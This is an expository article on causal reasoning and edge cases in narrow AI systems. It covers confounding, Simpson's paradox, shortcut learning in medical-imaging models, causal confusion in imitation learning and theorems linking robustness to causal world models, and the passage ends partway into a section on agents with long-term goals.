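# Causal reasoning and edge-case handling in narrow AI systems

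## Narrow systems, causal questions and edge cases

A narrow AI system is a model or agent built and trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Examples include programs that forecast the weather, steer a car, predict the shape of a protein or estimate what a drug will do for a patient. Most of them learn from patterns in past data, which is enough as long as the future resembles the past. Those patterns may not be enough to predict what happens when somebody acts, or to handle edge cases, which are inputs that were rare or absent in training. Both seem to require some knowledge of cause and effect. How much causal knowledge a narrow system can acquire, and how much that knowledge helps with unusual inputs, are partly mathematical and partly empirical questions.

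### Where "narrow" ends

The boundary between narrow and general systems is not sharp. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an older two-way split, in which narrow systems perform "clearly scoped tasks" and general ones can also do things like learn new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer degrees of generality. An agent that masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games, is low on their five-level scale and still narrow by any ordinary use of the word.

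Driving is the awkward case. Many recent driving models start life as general vision-language models, which can already discuss a photograph or write prose. Engineers then train them further on driving until they output a planned path for the car, often with a written reason attached. The overlap is close enough that Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, a test of causal reasoning in driving models, could compare driving models with the general-purpose models that share their language backbone. The driving versions count as narrow all the same, because what settles the matter is the job that engineers trained the model for and gave it, wherever its weights began. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a related point about agents: one foundation model can have very different profiles depending on the environment and tools around it. (The general start may still matter for what a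 driving model knows about, say, ambulances. It just doesn't turn the driving model into a general system.)

### Graphs, confounders and interventions

In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow. *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), uses the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise and fall together because both increase in hot weather. The graph has an arrow from temperature to sales, another from temperature to crime, and none between sales and crime. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

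Now suppose a city closes every ice cream shop. Sales fall to zero whatever the temperature, so the analyst deletes the arrow from temperature to sales. Nothing then connects sales to crime, and crime doesn't change. Closing the shops is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside, whereas an observer only records the variable's value. The notation for setting X to x is do(X = x). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X turned out to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X to x in every case. Looking only at days with low sales picks out cold days, which have less crime, but forcing sales down in a heatwave doesn't lower the temperature.

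A causal graph records only which variables feed into which. A full causal model adds a rule for each variable, usually a function of the variables with arrows into it plus some random background influence. Given the rules, anyone can compute the result of an intervention by replacing the rule for X with the constant x, keeping the other rules, and running the model. This assumes that the intervention doesn't change the other rules, which is sometimes false. Pearl and colleagues mention that a drug may work differently for a patient forced to take it against religious objections than for a willing patient.

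### One driving scene, three levels of question

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. A scene from Chembu and colleagues has a question at each level. A car approaches an intersection where the light is green, a pedestrian stands by the crosswalk, and another car is parked on the right.

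| Level | Question about the scene | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What usually goes along with the car driving on? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | What would the car do if the light turned red? | P(y \| do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | The car did drive on. Would it have done so had the light been red? | P(y had X been x \| what in fact happened) |

The interventional and counterfactual questions sound alike, but the first is about cars in such scenes generally, while the second is about this car on this occasion. The counterfactual question holds fixed everything that was true at the time, including whatever the car's actual behaviour reveals about it, and changes only the light. Crash investigators ask counterfactual questions. Experiments mostly cannot answer them, since nobody can run the same moment twice, though Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual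 Inferences*, discuss some counterfactual quantities that a special randomised design can sample.

### When the treated do worse and the treatment works

Predicting outcomes from observed data and predicting the effect of an action can lead to opposite medical decisions. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases, doctors give a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

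| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated patients (58% against 72%), yet the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points among both severe and mild cases. Severity is a confounder because it makes doctors more likely to treat and patients less likely to recover. The overall rates therefore compare a treated group that is four-fifths severe cases with an untreated group that is four-fifths mild cases.

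To find out what treating everyone would do, consider what would stay the same. Half the patients would still be severe. A patient of given severity would still respond to the treatment as before. Only the doctors' rule for choosing whom to treat would go. So the right calculation keeps the recovery rates inside each severity group and weights them by the share of each group in the whole population. With X for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for severity, this is the adjustment formula:

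P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 70%. Treating no one gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The raw comparison differs only in its weights, which are P(Z = z | X = x), the mix of severities among patients who got x.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the share of cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall but lower within every age group. That can only happen if the two countries' cases had different mixes of ages. The reversal cannot occur when the grouping variable and the treatment are uncorrelated, which is one way to see why randomised trials work. Assigning treatment by coin toss removes the link between severity and treatment. Full reversals seem to be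 uncommon. The entry cites simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of tables, under particular assumptions about how the tables arise. But confounding can badly distort an estimate without changing its sign.

Splitting the data into groups is not always correct. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the rows represent high and low blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug affects, and nothing influenced who got the drug. There is then no confounder. The treated patients recover less often because the drug raises blood pressure in many of them, which prevents more recoveries than the drug adds within each group. The correct figures are the raw ones, 58% and 72%. Pearl and colleagues make this argument with their own blood pressure example. The same thousand records support opposite recommendations, depending on whether a patient's group affects who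 gets the drug or the drug affects the patient's group.

Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case where the error runs in the more dangerous direction. Among their imaginary patients, 74% of those who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. Physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with hypertension, all of whom are also naturally resistant to the disease, and the drug helps only resistant patients. A model trained on these records could predict survival well and still lead to disastrous policy. Adjusting for hypertension corrects the estimate even if nobody measures resistance, because the physicians based their decisions on hypertension. Pearl and colleagues give the general rule that adjusting for the variables with arrows into the treatment in a causal diagram is enough, provided those variables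 were recorded.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In general, even a very large dataset won't reveal which way the causal arrows point, and neither more observations of the same kind nor more computing will help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that the facts at one level almost never determine the facts at the level above. "Almost never" means that if a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of an exception is zero. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every causal model, another one produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

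One of their small examples shows that two different worlds can produce the same data. In the first world, treatment and recovery are independent coin tosses, and the treatment does nothing. In the second, the records are identical, with half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovering, but treating everyone would raise recovery to 75%. The records don't show this benefit because the patients who would benefit are exactly those who never get the treatment.

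Experiments also can't answer every counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two worlds in which a perfect trial would find no average effect. In one, the treatment does nothing, so a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. In the other, the treatment kills some patients and saves others, and the same patient would have lived without it.

Causal inference is still possible, as the same work stresses, but it requires more than observations. Yang and Bareinboim quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's statement of this principle, "no causes in, no causes out". A correct causal graph is always enough to turn observations into predictions about interventions if every confounder is measured. If some confounders are unmeasured, the graph is only sometimes enough. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph and the same data in which an intervention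 succeeds with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Some methods start from weaker assumptions and recover parts of the graph from observations by assuming, roughly, that independences in the data are not coincidences. Researchers can also intervene and observe what happens.

Narrow systems differ in which remedies they can use. A game-playing program trains on the results of its own moves, so its training data already contain interventions. A weather model trained on archives learns from records of weather it did not influence. A driving model trained on recordings of human drivers has the same problem as someone studying the hospital's records, because the drivers had reasons for their actions that the cameras may not have captured.

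### Distribution shift and edge cases

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, treat many shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data, such as moving the objects in an image, adding noise to a sensor, or changing the starting conditions. This ties robustness directly to causation. Suppose a second hospital assigns the treatment by coin toss. A model that learned to predict recovery from treatment alone will predict recovery rates of 58% and 72%, but the actual rates will be 70% and 60%. A model that learned the four recovery rates within the severity groups needs no correction, because the shift changed how patients were assigned to treatment but not how they respond to it. Richens and Everitt name two kinds of shift that don't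 fit this description naturally: changes in which variables exist, and selection effects in how cases enter the data.

Edge cases are harder to define, because whether an input is unusual depends on the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, criticize lists of odd scenarios for overlooking this. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler had driving systems that worked only in traffic jams. Schmidt et al. define a corner case as an input with probability close to zero under the training data. Fog is a corner case for a model trained without foggy images, and stops being one when engineers add them to the training data.

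For asking what causal knowledge can contribute, it helps to sort edge cases by how they depart from the training data.

Some edge cases are rare but do appear in the training data. For example, a training set may have a handful of clips in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. Schmidt and colleagues classify such scenes separately as "observability" corner cases, because the model has to infer what the camera cannot see from context or prior knowledge. A model can still learn the risk from these clips, but doing so may add little to the average accuracy it is trained for.

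Other edge cases combine familiar values in a new way. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) gives the examples of a tree in the middle of the street and a demonstration, where only the number of people is unusual. In the hospital, the equivalent would be an untreated severe patient if doctors had always treated severe cases. The adjustment formula would then lack the 40% rate for untreated severe patients, and reweighting the other rates couldn't supply it. If we assumed that the treatment adds the same ten points at every severity, we could calculate the missing rate from the other three, and the result would be right in this case. But that assumption about how treatment and severity combine doesn't follow from the graph alone.

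Other edge cases involve values beyond the range of the data, such as a temperature above any on record, a dose larger than anyone has tried or, roughly speaking, an animal of a species missing from the training images. A causal graph helps least in these cases because it shows which variables affect which, but not the shape of the functions relating them. If the record stops at 42°C, knowing that heat affects power demand isn't enough to predict demand at 50°C. A physical law, or a good reason to trust a particular curve, could help more.

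### Three tests for a workable intuition about causation

A system can have a workable intuition about causation without an explicit causal graph, and an outsider can check for that intuition from the system's behaviour. People don't have explicit causal graphs in their heads, so it would be odd to require one of a self-driving car.

The system should predict the results of interventions. In the hospital example, it should answer 70% if everyone is treated and 60% if no one is. A fair test would compare these answers with results from a trial or a trusted simulator, because testing on more records from the same hospital would give the wrong model a better score.

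It should also ignore what has no influence. Chembu and colleagues define this for driving by sorting the objects in view into three categories. An object is active if removing it over a two-second window would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading, as removing the green light would. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one after a single physically possible change within half a second, like the pedestrian at the kerb. Anything else is a distractor, and deleting it should not change the planned path. The dormant category is needed because a car that ignored everything with no current effect would ignore the pedestrian.

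The system should also stay accurate when correlations break, as they do when the second hospital starts tossing coins. Such breaks reveal reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training without determining it.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that predicts 65% recovery for every patient is completely unaffected by irrelevant details, but its predictions contain no information about the treatment's effect. A model can also perform well under every shift its engineers thought of and fail under one they didn't, so how much a pass on the last test shows depends on the range of shifts tested. All three tests measure behaviour. Theorems can partly answer the separate question of whether a system that passes them must contain a world model, meaning some internal or implied account of how its environment changes.

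## How training for prediction produces shortcuts

Most narrow systems learn by reducing prediction error. Engineers collect records that pair an input, such as an X-ray, with the right answer, such as whether the patient had pneumonia. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those answers. This procedure does not distinguish features that determine the answer from those that merely accompany it.

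### Why any stable correlate lowers the error

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors treat the condition by inserting a drain into the chest, and many patients already had a drain when the technician took the image. A drain appears in 80 of the 100 images with a collapsed lung and in 20 of the other 900. The drain is usually there because a doctor has already found a collapsed lung, not because drains cause the collapse.

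A model with no information about an image does best by predicting 10% every time, for an average squared error of 0.09. A model that looks only for drains, and not at the lung, would predict 80% when it finds one and about 2% when it doesn't. Its average squared error is about 0.036, which is 60% lower.

In general, the best possible prediction under squared error is the average answer among cases with the same inputs, E[Y | X]. Giving the model another feature Z lowers the smallest achievable error by

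E[(E[Y | X, Z] − E[Y | X])²]

This quantity is never negative, and it is positive whenever Z changes the best prediction for some share of the cases. It depends on how much Z changes the prediction, regardless of whether Z is a cause of Y, an effect of Y or a by-product of a cause they share.

Engineers then test the model on records they set aside before training. This reveals whether a model has memorised its training cases, but not whether it is a drain detector, because the held-out images come from the same archive and show drains in the same proportions. The error is again about 0.036, and using ten times as many test images wouldn't change it. The model fails in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung arrive without a drain and it gives every one of them a 2% chance of having the condition.

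*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a shortcut can get into a model. In the first, the shortcut carries information that the legitimate features lack. Doctors draw ink around skin lesions they believe to be cancerous, and their judgement may rest on things the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate predictor on such photographs has to use the ink. In the second, the shortcut only duplicates information that the model could get legitimately. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robot learning, describes a hypothetical robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. The bowl's position then predicts the right grasp as well as the cup's position does, so training error doesn't favour either one, and something as arbitrary as the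 random starting weights may determine which the robot uses.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

The best-known case comes from a multi-institution project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that a rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Without that care, they are at much higher risk. If hospitals had followed the rule and sent asthmatic patients home, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept their death rate low.

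The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to fix that, such as deleting the asthma feature. They worried more about patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get unusually aggressive care. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a single visible weight that they could change by hand.

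Retellings tend to be more dramatic. Hutson (2021), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, writes that the algorithm recommended not admitting asthma patients. But Caruana and colleagues report that the models predicted risk, and that the researchers caught the problem before any clinical trial.

Two decades later, the same group trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 patients from the old project, with 46 features each. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The original project had missed these two patterns, which the researchers suspect have the same explanation. The model's AUC on 4,352 held-out patients was 0.857, the highest of the five methods they compared. But the held-out asthma patients had also received intensive care, so correcting the asthma term would, if anything, have lowered the score.

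### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

A shortcut is harder to find in an image, where it can be anywhere, than in a table, where asthma was a named column. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

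The combined score can be higher than both because a network can get most of it by telling the hospitals apart. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, has an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

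Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They tested each resulting network on images from the two training hospitals and from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
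| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on. Its performance in Indiana fell, but this result is less certain because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia images. Pooling the two real datasets did not visibly hurt performance in Indiana, where the pooled network's AUC was 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on one hospital each. But anyone who saw the pooled network's AUC of 0.931 on data from its training hospitals would have expected too much of it elsewhere.

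The same problem occurs within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two sets of images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Early Covid-19 detectors are an extreme example. Many were trained on X-rays of patients with Covid-19 from one collection and X-rays of patients without it from another, so any systematic difference between the collections separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and found that they lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Such a drop can have causes other than shortcuts. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions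 on the generalizability*, found that a Covid-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two datasets from the same institution, and the cause can't be determined from the drop alone. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested some other explanations. They found the same gap with simpler models, and also when they counted as positive only the images in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19.

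Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray moved the predictions towards the class that the new marker usually accompanied, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. This intervention is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in performance, because only the marker had changed.

They also warn that tests at outside hospitals can miss shortcuts. A network can detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both the original hospitals and new ones. If either correlates with Covid-19 in both places, the outside test won't reveal that the network is relying on it.

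Careful curation seems to remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a popular Covid-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This rules out only those two shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues had found poor generalisation even when the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain.

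Newer models, many of which learn from medical reports as well as images, still show signs of using shortcuts. The drain example from the start of this section is based on a real problem. An older network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text. That is encouraging, but it is only one model, and comparisons across separate studies are rough. Some of the drain labels were also wrong, and when the researchers checked five images themselves, they found drains in three labelled "no drain".

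*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in a large general model asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor was already worried. *RoentMod* (2025) identifies a different source of shortcuts, which is that many diagnostic models learn to detect several diseases at once, and those diseases can occur together. The researchers edited one finding into a real X-ray, checked how the model's other outputs changed, and found indications that such models use one disease as evidence for another.

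### Equal scores, different models

Because different features can fit the data equally well, training the same kind of model twice may produce different shortcuts. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of detectors partly for this reason. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test scores.

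Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2.5. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but solving the equations shows that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 6% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The forecast fails even though the causal structure is correct, because β and D can't be estimated separately from early case counts. Epidemiologists get the missing information from other sources, such as studies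 of how long patients remain infectious.

The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted images. A larger model, pretrained on far more data, was much more accurate on every corruption they reported. But its copies' scores still varied, and on low-contrast images they varied more than the smaller model's (a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8).

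D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra tests at other hours for patients who worry them, so a model can use the timing of a test as a shortcut for detecting the staff's suspicions. Fifteen versions of the model scored similarly on the ordinary test data. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in different versions. Even between two versions that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other. In a preliminary check, a version with no access to the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test data, so at least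 that shortcut was unnecessary.

A stress test therefore covers one trained model. Retraining with the same code and data produces a new model, which may have different shortcuts and needs its own test.

### Copying the previous action

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by predicting what an expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with two driving networks. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. It drives badly, while the second drives well despite having less information.

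A policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions, can score well just by repeating the driver's previous action. Suppose a log of 10,000 driving frames contains 20 braking episodes of 50 frames each. A policy that never brakes matches the driver on 90% of frames. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the first frame of each episode and the first frame after it, so it makes 40 errors and matches the driver on 99.6% of frames. It gets 980 of the 1,000 braking frames right but misses the start of every braking episode.

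A policy that responds to the road, but starts braking two frames late and releases the brake three frames late in each episode, makes 100 errors and scores 99.0%, so it ranks below the copier. A second log from the same driver would give the same ranking. In actual driving, however, the previous action is the policy's own, not the driver's. The copier starts without braking and keeps repeating that action, so it never brakes. Scoring the braking onsets separately would reveal this problem, because the copier gets none of the 20 right.

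A real network would receive camera images along with the previous action, and the best predictor would use both. But once the network has learned to copy the previous action, it can learn about the road from only 40 frames in 10,000. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) likewise argues that a standard imitator with access to the last action learns to repeat it because an expert's successive actions are so highly correlated.

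De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of several simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small symbol. The network given the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than the one without it, but played worse. Across the tasks, networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up. De Haan and colleagues also cite results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving simulation, in which some policies received the car's recent path as well as the current view.

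| | Held-out prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the policy that looked worse on held-out data did better on every driving measure. History is useful to a driver because judging how fast the next car is approaching takes more than one frame, but the same history also reveals what the driver was just doing.

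*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) presents a robot policy that learns which parts of its input to use. The policy generalised better than a standard imitator, but it succeeded only 2% of the time when the researchers made it use every input. They suggest this was partly because it had had little training with all its inputs switched on.

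### When a shortcut does no harm

A shortcut is harmless while its correlation holds, as de Haan and colleagues acknowledge, and it can even be the right thing to use. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract on the asthma case, points out that asthma patients with pneumonia do have a lower risk if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that wants to forecast next month's pneumonia deaths under its current rules should keep the asthma term, because removing it would make the forecast worse. The term becomes dangerous when the prediction helps decide who gets that treatment.

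Pure forecasting may therefore not need causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and a forecaster who isn't trying to change the weather only needs that correlation to last. Causal knowledge helps in judging whether it will. Someone who knows that a barometer responds to air pressure can work out that it will fall when carried up a mountain in good weather, even if no record includes a mountain. The epidemic shows another limit, since the early data support good forecasts for next week but almost none for the peak.

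A correlation can also hold at every hospital and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues note that chest drains accompany collapsed lungs wherever doctors treat the condition, so a model that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs might pass tests at many hospitals. It would fail on patients whose collapsed lung nobody has found yet. These patients most need the model to be right, but they account for a small share of the images in an archive.

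## When good performance requires a causal model

A shortcut fails when the correlation it relies on breaks. So a system that keeps performing well however the correlations change seems to need some knowledge of causes. This is a theorem under some assumptions, and how much it implies about narrow systems depends on them.

As Richens and Everitt point out, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows only that some best controller of a system responds in a fixed way to each of the system's states. That response could be trivial, such as doing the same thing in every state, so the theorem does not prove that any good controller must contain a model of the system, although people often cite it as proof.

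### Tasks, shifts and regret

Richens and Everitt represent a task as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with a decision node and a utility node. Arrows run into the decision from whatever the agent observes, and the utility is a number that measures how well things turn out. The agent can be any system that chooses an output. For an image classifier, the decision is the label, and the utility is higher when the label is right.

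Suppose a route planner sends delivery vans along either a valley road or a hill road. A van on the valley road scores 1 if the road is dry and 0 if it has flooded. The hill road is slower and always scores 0.6. A sluice gate upstream is open on half of all days. The valley road floods on 30% of days when the gate is open and 10% of days when it is shut. The planner observes neither the gate nor the road.

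The planner's regret is the average utility of the best possible policy minus the average utility of its own policy. On an ordinary day the flood risk is 20%, so the valley road has an average utility of 0.8. A planner that chose the hill road would have a regret of 0.2.

The theorem is about regret under distribution shifts, which Richens and Everitt model as local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as holding the gate open, swapping open for shut, or adding five degrees to a temperature. This restriction avoids circularity, because a change like "open the gate whenever the road floods" makes sense only if the gate doesn't already affect the flooding. Interventions can also be mixed, so that each happens with some probability. The agent cannot retrain, but it knows which shift has occurred. Knowing the shift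 makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know, an agent facing unknown shifts needs to know as well.

There are two more assumptions. First, the agent's decision can affect its utility directly, but not by changing the other variables that determine utility. The planner meets this condition because vans don't cause floods. Second, the best decision must depend on the circumstances, because otherwise the agent could ignore them.

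Under these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all tasks, the best policies for every mixture of local interventions together determine the causal graph and its probabilities for all variables that influence the utility. If the agent is imperfect but its regret never exceeds δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may omit weak causal links.

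### Reading causes off an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the causal model. Suppose an investigator knows the payoffs and can ask the planner what it would do under any shift, but knows nothing about the gate or the floods. She tells the planner that somebody will hold the gate open on a share q of days, and that somebody will deliberately flood the valley road on the rest. The planner won't know which kind of day it is.

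When q = 1, the valley road earns 0.7 on average, so the planner chooses it. When q = 0, the road is always under water, so the planner chooses the hill. In between, its choice flips at the point where the two roads earn the same:

q × (1 − 0.3) = 0.6, so q ≈ 0.857

The investigator sees only the value of q at which the choice flips, but she can use it to solve for the flood risk. With the gate held open, the risk is 1 − 0.6/0.857, or 30%. When she repeats the procedure with the gate held shut, the choice flips at q ≈ 0.667, which gives a risk of 10%. Since the two risks differ, the gate influences the flooding. If the gate and the floods were correlated only because heavy rain affected both, the two risks would be the same.

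Finally, she leaves the gate alone. The flip comes at q = 0.75, which means the overall flood risk is 20%. That is halfway between 10% and 30%, so the gate must be open half the time. She can therefore infer how often a gate upstream is open from the planner's choices of road alone. The full proof repeats this step, starting from the variables that affect the utility directly and working back to their causes.

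Now suppose the planner's regret can be as high as 0.03. Its choice may then flip anywhere the two roads' average earnings are within 0.03 of each other. The investigator's estimates become ranges of 26% to 33% with the gate open and 5% to 14% with it shut. These don't overlap, so she can still tell that the gate matters. If the true risks had been 12% and 10%, the ranges would have overlapped and she couldn't have told.

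As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost all" means that exceptions have probability zero. The exceptions are tasks in which a variable affects the utility without changing its average, such as by making it more spread out. An agent that maximises average utility would have no reason to respond to such a variable, so we could not learn about the variable from the agent's choices.

Conversely, anyone with the causal model can compute the best policy under every shift, for this utility or any other that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to its errors. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how to plan with a causal model when the agent doesn't know which shift has occurred. The agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and the shift, and the problem retains the mathematical structure that standard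 planning methods rely on.

The necessity result shows that somebody could work out the causal model from the agent's policies, but it doesn't establish that the agent stores a graph or uses one when it decides.

The result also limits what any training method can achieve. If a method produced low regret under every local shift, its training data and built-in assumptions would together have to determine the causal graph. Richens and Everitt discuss a classifier whose label causes the feature it sees, as a collapsed lung leads to a chest drain. Labelled records from one archive generally don't show which causes which. Unlabelled images from a hospital where collapsed lungs are more common could help, because a change in the frequency of the cause also changes the frequency of its effect.

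### A narrow task needs only a narrow causal model

The theorem covers only variables that influence the utility, either directly or through the agent's decision. If floodwater also damages a farmer's field but the damage doesn't affect deliveries, the planner can have zero regret under every shift without modeling the field.

The relevant variables can still be more numerous than they look. They include causes the agent never observes, like the gate, because a shift in them can change the best decision. They also include the signals the agent's decision depends on. An X-ray classifier that was robust to every local shift would have to model how drains relate to collapsed lungs, because a shift in that relationship can make drains an unreliable sign.

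A task can have a narrow purpose even when its outcome has many causes. The result of a chess game depends on the positions of the pieces and the moves of two players. Whether a car completes its trip safely depends on the weather, the road surface, the brakes and what everybody nearby is about to do. Both tasks are narrow by the usual definition, but a fully robust driver would need a far larger causal model than a chess player.

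### Agents that pursue long-term goals

An agent in a fixed environment never faces a distribution shift, so the 2024 theorem doesn't apply to it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider a range of goals instead of a range of shifts. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other.

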